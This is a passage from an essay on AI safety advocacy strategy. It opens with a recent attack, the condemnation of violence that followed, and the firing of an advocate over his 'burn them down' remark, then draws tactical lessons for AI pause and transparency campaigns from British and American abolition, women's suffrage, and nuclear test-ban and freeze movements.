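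Disowning radicals has drawbacks even when it works. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a video producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. In podcast clips, he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the companies' labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the remark and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The centre was probably right to let him go, but it lost someone it had chosen because he could reach ordinary people.

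PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because frightened people who have no organisation will act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced a wave of attacks on oil executives. The argument is plausible, but this case gives it little support, because the suspect had found a peaceful organisation and its moderators had warned him. However, he had never taken part in its campaigns, and a chat server offers much less company and supervision than a local group.

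### Reasons for refusing violence

After the attack, a critic on X complained that people worried about extinction were condemning violence mainly because it doesn't work. The complaint had some merit. The researcher David Krueger denounced violent attacks and said they would backfire. Nate Soares argued that when people kill for a cause, leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

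Arguments about the effects of violence may be the most likely to persuade someone who has already decided that saving humanity justifies anything, but they are a weak foundation for a whole movement. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, stones and bottles thrown at employees' cars made a moderate group slightly more popular. An advocate who rejected violence only because it backfires would have to reconsider after reading that, and almost any crime can seem minor compared with human extinction.

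PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". No survey result could change that position, which makes it an ethic of conviction, although the group's leaders otherwise treat a pause as a means to an end and would drop it for a better one. The two approaches fit together well, because a movement that tells people everyone might die needs to decide what it will not do about it before someone in its forum starts calculating whether violence would help.

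## What the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes show

Experiments on protest measure people's reactions over minutes or weeks. People who argue about AI protest often cite the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes to judge where a strategy leads over decades. Both movements split over whether to insist on everything they wanted or accept only part of it, and both eventually won. They are a biased sample, because movements that tried the same strategies and failed are less famous. But historians know enough about both to trace the results of particular choices.

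### Britain bans the trade and keeps slavery

William Wilberforce first asked Parliament to abolish the British slave trade in 1789, and Parliament did so in 1807, but slavery continued. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, explains that the abolitionists accepted this deliberately. The planters' lobby, the West India Interest, would have fought an attack on slavery as an attack on property. The abolitionists also believed that ending the trade would improve the lives of people already enslaved and gradually end slavery.

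The ban was worth having in itself, since British ships had been carrying tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic each year. But slaveholders in the British West Indies still held about 700,000 people when it took effect, and the conditions of the enslaved did not improve as the abolitionists had expected. The abolitionists in Parliament did not return to the subject until 1823, so they relied on a wrong forecast for about sixteen years. Even then they asked only for gradual emancipation. Their leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, hoped to start a process that would end slavery, "though not speedily".

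In 1831 younger campaigners who had lost patience, inspired partly by the writer Elizabeth Heyrick, formed the Agency Committee to demand immediate emancipation. That Christmas about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, and the colonial authorities put them down so brutally that some MPs called for immediate emancipation to avoid more bloodshed. At the 1832 election the committee asked candidates to pledge their support, and over 200 who pledged it won seats. The planters lost many of their allies at the same election, because Parliament had just abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where a patron could pick the MP.

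In 1833 Parliament ended slavery in most British colonies, but paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of that year's government spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Only children under six became free at once. Everyone else was required to keep working without pay as an "apprentice" to their former owner, for four years if they were domestic servants and six if they worked on the land, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Emancipation*. But employers could not split up apprentices' families, and an apprentice could buy his release even if his employer objected, according to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*. After protests, apprenticeship ended for everyone in August 1838.

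Historians disagree about why Britain gave up slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the Caribbean colonies had lost much of their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that they were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade, which leaves a larger role for the campaign. In Baker's account, the election pledges mattered, but so did a new Whig government, electoral reform and the rebellion. The immediatists had been organised for only two years when they won, so they can't be solely responsible for the result, but the gradualists had achieved less over a much longer period.

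### Garrison and the Liberty Party

In 1829 the American journalist William Lloyd Garrison endorsed gradual abolition in a speech in Boston. He retracted this in the first issue of his newspaper, *The Liberator*, on 1 January 1831, and asked the pardon of God, his country and the slaves. He promised to be "as harsh as truth, and as uncompromising as justice". Critics said his language was delaying emancipation, but he called the charge untrue, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *The Liberator (first issue)*. Even Garrison, then, chose to defend his methods by their results.

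Garrison came to see the US Constitution as a "covenant with death", a phrase quoted in AEI's *Slavery, Equality, and the American Revolution*. He refused to vote under it and wanted to end slavery by persuading Americans that it was a sin.

In 1840 the American Anti-Slavery Society split over whether women should help run it and whether abolitionists should stand for office, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement*. Garrison kept control, and the brothers Lewis and Arthur Tappan left with about 300 supporters because they thought other reforms, such as women's rights, would put people off the antislavery cause. Their rival society kept to conventional views of women's role, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement*.

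Other opponents of Garrison founded the Liberty Party and nominated James Birney for president. He got 0.3% of the vote in 1840 and 2.3% in 1844. *Liberty Party*, from the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, says that his votes in New York indirectly gave the 1844 election to James K. Polk, who wanted to annex Texas, where slavery was legal. Polk's opponent, Henry Clay, was a slaveholder who had mostly opposed annexation. Birney won 15,800 votes in New York, according to DPLA's *James Birney and the Liberty Party, 1840 and 1844*, and Polk carried the state by about 5,100. If a third of Birney's voters there had switched to Clay, Clay would have become president.

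Abraham Lincoln, who had supported Clay, complained about this in his 1845 *Letter to Williamson Durley* (Teaching American History). A Liberty Party supporter had told him, "We are not to do evil that good may come." Lincoln agreed with the principle but doubted that it applied. If electing Clay would have prevented the extension of slavery, he asked, how could voting for him have been evil? Weber later made much the same objection to the ethic of conviction.

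Lincoln had a good argument, but the consequences of the election soon became much harder to judge. Polk went to war with Mexico and took an enormous territory. The quarrel over whether to allow slavery there helped to break up the old parties and create the Republican Party, which Lincoln led into the Civil War. If the Liberty voters did elect Polk, they may have helped to end slavery sooner. This should caution anyone who feels sure what a protest vote will lead to, but it doesn't show that the Liberty voters voted responsibly, because they could not have foreseen it.

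### A narrower aim wins more votes

In 1848 the Liberty Party merged into the Free Soil Party, which opposed the spread of slavery into new territories instead of demanding abolition everywhere. The Bill of Rights Institute's *The Free Soil Party* says the new party added moderate policies on land, tariffs and the national debt to attract as many voters as possible. The Republicans adopted the same narrow aim on slavery after 1854.

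| Presidential election | Party | Share of the popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty | 0.3% |
| 1844 | Liberty | 2.3% |
| 1848 | Free Soil | 10% |
| 1852 | Free Soil | 5% |
| 1856 | Republican | 33% |
| 1860 | Republican | 40% (won) |

The narrower aim was only one reason for the increase. Northern voters were also furious about the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854, which let slavery spread to land that an earlier compromise had kept free.

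Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and become a famous speaker on Garrison's side, gradually changed his mind about the Constitution and voting. In 1851 Garrison's society debated a proposal to recommend only newspapers that called the Constitution pro-slavery. In The North Star's *Change of Opinion Announced*, Douglass said that his paper no longer qualified. He later wrote in his memoirs, transcribed on FromThePage, that to abstain from voting was to refuse a "legitimate and powerful means for abolishing slavery".

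Douglass still had to decide whom to vote for. Salmon Chase became the first Republican governor of Ohio in 1855 after promising "not to touch slavery" in the South, according to Wallace. That year Douglass helped found a rival party of radical abolitionists. In May 1856 he attended its convention in Syracuse, whose organisers thought the Republicans were weak on slavery, according to the Frederick Douglass Papers Project's *The Political Response to Slavery's Aggressions*. Eleven weeks later he endorsed the Republican candidate for president. Garrison accused him of selling out for personal gain.

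Douglass wrote in *Life and Times of Frederick Douglass* that some of these northern allies "cared nothing for the slave" but did not want slaveholders to shut them and their children out of the West. He knew this and supported them anyway, and he went on demanding abolition. In the same memoir he wrote "Measures change, principles never" to sum up how the Liberty and Free Soil parties had made way for the Republicans.

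### War frees the slaves

Lincoln had no plan to abolish slavery quickly. In 1858 he said that ending it peacefully would probably take at least a hundred years. When he won in 1860 he promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but seven states left the Union before he took office, and four more followed. Slaveholders had treated a limited measure, stopping slavery's spread, as an attack on slavery itself. In the long run they may have been right, since Lincoln hoped the measure would cause slavery to die out.

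In 1862 Lincoln offered federal money to slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually, but they refused. On 1 January 1863 he declared that all slaves in areas still in rebellion were free, and justified this as a military measure. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865, after a war that had killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

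Neither strategy had worked as its supporters expected. The historian James Brewer Stewart, quoted by Liberty Fund (2017), says that two decades of preaching against slavery had produced more people in bondage instead of emancipation. The census counted about 2 million slaves in 1830 and 3.2 million in 1850. The Republicans had hoped to contain slavery without a war.

Historians still argue over who deserves credit for ending American slavery. Ira Berlin emphasised the slaves who fled to the Union army and forced the government to decide what to do with them. James McPherson replied that they had a Union army to flee to only because Lincoln won the 1860 election and then refused to let slavery spread or the South secede. Garrison's part is even harder to measure. He helped to make slavery a moral question in the North, but he also gave southern politicians a frightening enemy to campaign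 against.

### Votes for black men, but not for women

After the war, abolitionists and campaigners for women's rights worked together in the American Equal Rights Association. The proposed Fifteenth Amendment divided them because it would bar states from denying the vote because of race but still let them deny it to women. Douglass supported it, saying the vote was "a matter of life and death" for black people in the former slave states. Susan B. Anthony and Elizabeth Cady Stanton opposed any amendment that left out women.

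They argued about this at the association's meeting in May 1869. The National Park Service's *Why the Women's Rights Movement Split Over the 15th Amendment* quotes Anthony as saying that if not everyone could have the vote, it should go "to the most intelligent first". Douglass objected to Stanton's racist language. In a speech published by Speaking While Female as *In Favor of the 15th Amendment*, the suffragist Lucy Stone said both sides were "perhaps right", but she supported the amendment. Black women had reason to distrust both sides. Sojourner Truth complained that people were talking about black men's rights but not black women's.

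The association broke up. Stanton and Anthony founded one suffrage organisation, which campaigned for a federal amendment for women's suffrage. Stone helped found another, which worked on state laws. The historian Sally McMillen thinks the split was probably inevitable but helped delay women's suffrage. DuBois, in *Reconstruction and the Battle for Women Suffrage*, calls the suffragists' position an extremely difficult quandary, because arguing for their own rights might mean opposing an advance for former slaves.

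Opposing the Fifteenth Amendment gained women nothing, because the states ratified it in 1870 anyway. Lucy Stone's side, which supported it, had hoped that women's turn would come next, but a women's suffrage amendment took another fifty years. An ally who says that another group's turn will come next is making a forecast, and he has less reason to help once he has what he wanted.

### Carrie Catt's plan and Alice Paul's pickets

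The two organisations reunited in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA). Wyoming was then the only state where women could vote on equal terms with men, and the Senate had rejected a federal amendment by 34 votes to 16 three years earlier. By 1913 nine states had adopted full suffrage.

Carrie Chapman Catt, who had returned as NAWSA's president, presented a "winning plan" in September 1916. According to the Library of Congress' *Shall Not Be Denied*, the association would avoid states it considered hopeless, mostly in the South, pay for campaigns in promising ones, lobby for a federal amendment and prepare for ratification. State victories made the federal amendment easier to pass because they created members of Congress who needed women's votes. NAWSA won a referendum in New York in 1917. Catt supported the war effort after America entered the First World War that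 April, and opposed militant protest.

Alice Paul's smaller National Woman's Party (NWP) began picketing the White House in January 1917 and continued during the war. Police arrested picketers for obstructing traffic. The prisoners went on hunger strike, and the authorities force-fed them. The party also lobbied senators. Its lobbyist Maud Younger kept index cards on their habits, and if a senator usually reached his office at 7:30, she had somebody waiting outside at 7:29, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate and Women's Fight for the Vote*.

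President Woodrow Wilson, who had told an aide in 1911 that he was "irreconcilably opposed to woman suffrage", endorsed the amendment in January 1918. The House approved it the next day with exactly the number of votes it needed. It also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and in September Wilson went there to plead for it.

| Date | Chamber | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1914 | Senate | 35 | 34 | 11 votes short |
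| January 1915 | House | 174 | 204 | Failed |
| January 1918 | House | 274 | 136 | Passed |
| October 1918 | Senate | 62 | 34 | 2 votes short |
| February 1919 | Senate | 63 | 33 | 1 vote short |
| May 1919 | House | 304 | 89 | Passed |
| June 1919 | Senate | 56 | 25 | Passed |

Most of these figures come from Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*. The Senate totals for October 1918 and February 1919 include absent senators who had declared their positions.

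The suffrage amendment fell one vote short in the Senate in February 1919, and Alice Paul had counted on William Borah's vote. The Idaho senator favoured women's suffrage but thought each state should decide. Shortly before the 1918 election, with his lead shrinking, he met Paul, who then told her supporters in Idaho that he would vote for the amendment if he won. She called off the campaign against him while he was telegraphing his own supporters that his position had not changed. He won by nearly 30 points and voted against the amendment. The pledges that British abolitionists collected in 1832 had been harder to break because they were public.

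The new Congress passed the amendment four months later. Tennessee completed ratification in August 1920, by a single vote in its legislature.

### Who won Wilson over?

Members of the two organisations wrote the first histories of the campaign and disagreed sharply about why Wilson had changed his mind. *Woodrow Wilson's Conversion Experience* (Behn, 2004) reviews the dispute. NAWSA's members credited patient lobbying and women's war work, while the NWP's credited the pickets and their campaign to punish the Democrats at elections as the party in power. Later historians also disagreed. Eleanor Flexner thought that the NWP had revived the federal amendment between 1913 and 1916, but that its militancy afterwards probably did not help. Christine Lunardini argued that the NWP's election campaigns had convinced Wilson that his party would suffer if he did nothing.

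Behn sides with NAWSA. Wilson's most trusted advisers told him not to fear that women in the western states would desert the Democrats over suffrage alone, and the 1914 and 1916 election results proved them right. In most of their letters to headquarters, NWP members reported that local newspapers were hostile to the picketing or didn't cover it. By contrast, the Senate Historical Office says that public anger at the treatment of the jailed picketers finally prompted Wilson to act.

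Behn's evidence about the newspapers is strong, but Behn also says that NAWSA gained a great deal with Wilson and Congress by distinguishing itself from the militants. It could not have done this without them, so the NWP may have helped the amendment even while making itself unpopular. Radical tactics had a similar effect in the American experiments on animal rights and climate protest. The historian David Morgan, whose work Behn builds on, pays more attention to party politics and to opponents such as the liquor industry, which feared that women would vote for prohibition.

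### The price of Southern support

A constitutional amendment needed three-quarters of the states, so suffragists wanted the support of at least some Southern states. In the 1890s NAWSA pursued what Spruill, in *Nemesis*, calls a "southern strategy". It recruited well-connected white women and suggested that their votes would help preserve white supremacy. It held conferences in Atlanta and New Orleans and banned African Americans from both. By 1903 most suffragists could see that the strategy had failed. Southern politicians had found other ways to stop black men from voting, such as literacy tests and poll taxes, and did not need white women's votes.

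NAWSA did have a limit. When some suffragists in Mississippi proposed giving the vote to white women only, its president, Anna Howard Shaw, refused to endorse the idea, saying it would suggest that suffragists did not really believe in the justice of their cause. But white organisers told black women to march at the back of the 1913 suffrage parade in Washington. Catt later wrote to a North Carolina congressman that if the South was serious about white supremacy, supporting the amendment was its "surest tactics". DocsTeach reproduces the letter.

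The effect of these appeals is hard to judge. Southern Democrats were still the main obstacle in February 1919, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Today in Herstory*, and most Southern states refused to ratify. But the amendment passed narrowly enough that a few Southern votes mattered, and Tennessee was the last state needed to ratify it.

Black women in the South suffered most of the consequences. Officials used the same tests and taxes against them that they had used against black men. A resident of Shreveport, Louisiana, reported that about 600 black women had tried to register in 1920 and four had succeeded. In Birmingham, Alabama, Lula Murry recited the Fifteenth Amendment to a registrar from memory and still could not register. A federal attorney practically admitted that such officials were biased but said he could do nothing about it. Congress did not properly enforce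 black women's right to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

An agreement to maintain this system would fail Margalit's test, but the amendment contained no such agreement. In 1914 the Senate had rejected a proposal to limit it to white women, and another that would also have repealed the Fifteenth Amendment. The suffragists did reassure Southern politicians that they could keep black people from voting regardless of the Constitution, though they might have won without doing so.

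### What carries over to AI

These campaigns had far more time than AI safety advocates may have. Wilberforce's first motion came 49 years before the end of apprenticeship, and the first American women's rights convention, in 1848, came 72 years before the Nineteenth Amendment. Suffragists who lost a vote could try again with the next Congress, but nobody could try again after human extinction. This counts against slow reform, but it doesn't favour an uncompromising demand either, since Garrison waited almost 35 years for abolition.

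Both campaigns also had victims who could speak for themselves. Slaves rebelled, fled and wrote memoirs, and suffragists described prison and force-feeding. AI has already harmed some people, but the people a future system might kill have not suffered yet, and most don't know they are at risk. An AI safety movement will probably find it harder to keep people angry.

The goals were also easier to achieve in stages. Women in Wyoming could vote while women in New York could not, and a senator from Oregon could assure his colleagues that his state had "learned to have no fear" of women in politics. Each victory created new voters who could help with the next one. State AI laws can build on each other, as the one in Illinois did, but they don't create a new group of voters. A global pause is even harder to achieve in stages, because a country that pauses alone is no safer than the countries that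 continue.

Some lessons don't depend on these advantages. The British abolitionists' sixteen-year delay is a good reason to check early whether a limited measure is having the effect that justified it. An advocate who supports a transparency law because she expects it to lead to compulsory audits should decide now how long to wait for the audits before concluding that the law hasn't led to them, and that wait has to be far shorter than sixteen years.

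She can also copy Douglass, who voted for the Republicans when they promised to leave Southern slavery alone, and still called for abolition. He didn't have to pretend that their aim was enough. His example is better for her than Garrison's or Catt's, though he was helped by a war that made his larger demand possible.

All three victories came with upheavals that the campaigners didn't control: a rebellion and electoral reform in Britain, the Civil War, and the First World War. Some campaigners were ready to use them. The Agency Committee had its pledges in time for the first election under the new rules, and NAWSA had a federal strategy in place before America went to war. This supports PauseAI's plan to organise before a shock, but it doesn't show that a useful shock will arrive before a fatal one.

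Modest aims can also provoke strong opposition. Slave states seceded over a promise to stop slavery from spreading, a far more extreme reaction than the AI companies' campaign against SB 1047. An advocate should therefore choose a limited measure for what it would do, since it may meet nearly as much opposition as a broader one.

Paying opponents to stop, as Parliament paid slaveholders in 1833, is unjust when they had no right to what they are giving up, but it can work. Governments could offer AI companies and their investors compensation for a pause. But a company that expected compensation would have a reason to keep building so that it could claim more. The 1807 ban on the slave trade had at least prevented slaveholders from importing more people to claim for, so a government trying this should cap the companies' computing power before it mentioned compensation.

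British taxpayers paid the £20 million, but the compromises also took freedom from apprentices and votes from black women in the South, and nobody had asked them. AI safety advocates could likewise trade away other people's protection. The federal draft of June 2026 might have overridden state rules that protect children from chatbots in exchange for better audits of frontier models. An advocate who cares mainly about extinction might think this a small loss, but she should at least ask the people who would lose protection first.

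## What the campaigns against nuclear weapons show

The campaigns against nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for AI safety because campaigners had to worry that a rival country would gain a decisive weapon if they won, a problem abolitionists and suffragists never faced. States were racing to build something that could end civilisation, and the people who understood it best included both its builders and its opponents. Between them, these people tried most of the strategies that AI safety advocates now argue about.

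### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, America's programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be" once the German threat was gone.

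Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and put off the moral debate until after the first test. Others waited until the end of the war with Japan, because they thought the bomb would save American lives. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about it. AI researchers who stay at their companies only on certain conditions could easily postpone their own deadlines in the same way.

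In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure didn't slow work on the bomb, and hardly anyone knew why he had gone. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he told people he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case therefore provides no evidence about what a public resignation can achieve.

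The scientists who stayed had little influence over the bomb either. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition about its use against Japan, but the petition never reached President Truman. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, asked Nikita Khrushchev for fewer large tests. According to *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025), Khrushchev ignored him, and Sakharov later became a dissident.

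After the war, scientists who had made different choices worked together. In 1946, physicists who had supported the bombing of Hiroshima and some who had opposed it formed an emergency committee to warn the public, as Wilson Quarterly's *Long March* recounts. Rotblat moved into medical physics, helped organise a travelling exhibition about atomic energy, and met former Manhattan Project colleagues again at the Pugwash conferences.

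### What Pugwash achieved

The Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped to found in 1957, let American and Soviet scientists talk privately, and some of those scientists advised their governments. At a 1962 meeting, they proposed sealed "black boxes" of instruments that could detect underground tests remotely, according to British Pugwash (2025). The boxes might have reduced the need for foreign inspectors.

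Their clearest success concerned missile defence. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow, eventually 64. The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal. According to von Hippel, American scientists met their Soviet counterparts after Pugwash conferences and convinced them that missile defences were counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. The two countries limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* cites an Urban Institute literature review that found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both this treaty and the 1963 test ban.

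Private persuasion may not have been enough. The US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, and residents objected. Von Hippel, a physicist, thinks Congress began listening to the system's scientific critics only after this. He argues that politicians are generally more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. However, Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes the debate as mostly confined to strategists, a few columnists and arms-control specialists, so von Hippel may exaggerate the residents' influence.

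### The treaty that moved tests underground

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Later in the decade radioactive strontium turned up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, ran an advertisement showing the famous baby doctor Benjamin Spock looking at a young girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing.

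Campaigners wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States insisted on seven or eight inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, but the Soviet Union would accept only about three. On 5 August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground.

| | 1945–1963 | 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **In the atmosphere or under water** | 459 | 69 |
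| **Underground** | 141 | 1,387 |
| **All tests** | 600 | 1,456 |

The totals come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the breakdown by period comes from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which had not signed, carried out all 69 later atmospheric tests.

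So the treaty had its promised effect but didn't stop weapons development. Boyer notes that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes almost three years when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. Worldwide, no later year came close to the 178 tests of 1962. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

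Public pressure collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in 1964. The treaty contributed to this decline because it removed the danger that people could find in their milk, radioactive fallout, even though the missiles remained. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also mentions exhaustion and better relations with the Soviet Union, and Boyer adds enthusiasm for nuclear power.

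Advocates who support AI transparency laws as first steps are making a bet similar to that of many supporters of the treaty. These laws may be less likely to reduce public pressure than the treaty was, because a published safety plan doesn't remove anything the public is angry about. A law that made chatbots safe for children could reduce that pressure more.

### Thirty-three years to a full ban

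Other agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 limits on missiles, but the comprehensive test ban didn't open for signature until September 1996. India blocked consensus in the negotiations, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still isn't in force. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But it can't take effect until 44 specific countries have all ratified it, and nine of them haven't, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because Republicans thought other countries would cheat. Russia withdrew its ratification in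 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025.

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, and its last test was in 2017. The full test ban treaty has helped make testing unacceptable, even though it isn't legally in force. But it came 33 years after the partial ban, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads in the meantime.

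### The Freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wanted a demand that anyone could understand. Peace groups were already calling for the United States to unilaterally stop producing nuclear weapons. In 1979 she told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* quotes her proposal for an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons. AI campaigners who ask for a global pause instead of a unilateral stop have made the same choice.

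Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how fast the campaign grew. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history until then. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot and in all but three of the cities and counties. These referendums covered about a third of the electorate. In polls, 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

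In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. The House version would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, argues that politicians used the freeze movement's popularity to win elections while watering down its demand. One White House aide advised adopting the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement's supporters. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, and Maar thinks this took away the campaign's momentum.

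The Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states. Most voters had supported a freeze, but the issue didn't decide their votes. Polls suggest a similar gap on AI, since most Americans think development is too fast but few seem to vote on it.

### Did the Freeze change Reagan's mind?

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, according to Kieninger. Historians disagree about whether the Freeze deserves any credit.

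Wittner gives the campaigns a lot of credit. Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution. In autumn 1983, during large protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and said that their ideas had influenced him.

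The opposing view is that Reagan's military build-up led the Soviets to negotiate. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes George Bush as saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". The historian John Lewis Gaddis also credits American strength, though former Soviet leaders denied that it had overawed them. Other historians say Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. Even some opponents of the bomb are sceptical about the Freeze. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* says that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984 and that the peace movement nearly died after Reagan's re-election.

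The White House paid attention to the nuclear freeze campaign, despite what Bush later said. Maar found memos in Reagan's archive showing that officials followed the campaign closely. In one, Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the issue might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". The memos are good evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it produced a treaty three years after the movement had faded. Wittner also goes too far in saying that both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, since the United States was still deploying new Trident missiles.

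The treaty's terms came from Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Most observers thought he had chosen terms the Soviets would refuse, but Gorbachev eventually accepted them. The Nation says campaigners failed to stop the American missiles arriving in 1983 but shaped the terms of the negotiations. If so, a government under pressure may make an offer it doesn't expect the other side to accept, and a later leader on that side may accept it.

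### Countries that stopped first

The history of testing also includes several pauses without a treaty, which bear on Irving's proposal that an AI company should stop and then restart if nobody follows:

- **1958–1961:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the following year had the most tests ever.
- **1985–1987:** Gorbachev stopped alone. America carried on, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.
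- **1991–1996:** The Soviet Union stopped in 1991, and France and the United States followed in 1992. France held a last series of tests in 1995–96 and China stopped in July 1996, weeks before the comprehensive treaty opened for signature.

Gorbachev's pause achieved something even though Reagan didn't join it. In May 1986 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group to verify the pause. American seismologists set up instruments 200 km from the test site in Kazakhstan, something like the remote monitoring that scientists had discussed at Pugwash 24 years earlier. A congressman held up their first seismogram in the House, which voted to join the pause. This is encouraging for Irving, but the Soviet Union could stop testing for 18 months and still have thousands of warheads, whereas an AI company that paused for that long might lose its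 whole lead.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI development, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, while a training run produces no tremor. Governments still argue about cheating on nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to help detect a type of hidden test that China is alleged to conduct. For AI, inspectors could count chips and watch data centres, but they would need the kind of access that Soviet leaders refused in 1963. Such access is conceivable now, since the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites in October 2026, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

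The comprehensive test ban allows computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so governments can still improve their weapons. A pause that covered only large training runs would leave a similar gap, because researchers could keep improving algorithms.

Agreements among a few countries were easier to reach. Two countries signed the INF Treaty and three negotiated the 1963 test ban, whereas nine are now keeping the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of force. America and China could start an AI pause together, but outsiders would matter more than France and China did when they stayed out of the 1963 ban. Every atmospheric test that the signatories gave up meant less fallout, whatever France did, but one outsider that built an uncontrollable AI could undo the whole benefit of a pause. A pause would also preserve the leading country's advantage. Critics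 made that complaint about the 1996 treaty, and China could make it about an AI treaty.

Commercial value is probably the largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Arms manufacturers could accept the 1963 test ban treaty because governments kept buying missiles, and governments could limit bomb tests while promoting nuclear power. AI companies sell the same models that campaigners fear, so a halt would directly threaten their income.

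With those differences in mind, the nuclear record supports making a public demand for a mutual halt while experts develop a workable way to verify it. The demand made the White House pay attention, and scientists had monitoring methods that politicians could use when relations improved. The record doesn't support refusing partial agreements, since the 1963 treaty protected people from fallout when no full ban was available. Campaigners erred by letting their organisations shrink after winning the treaty. AI safety advocates who win a limited law should have their next demand ready before the governor signs it.

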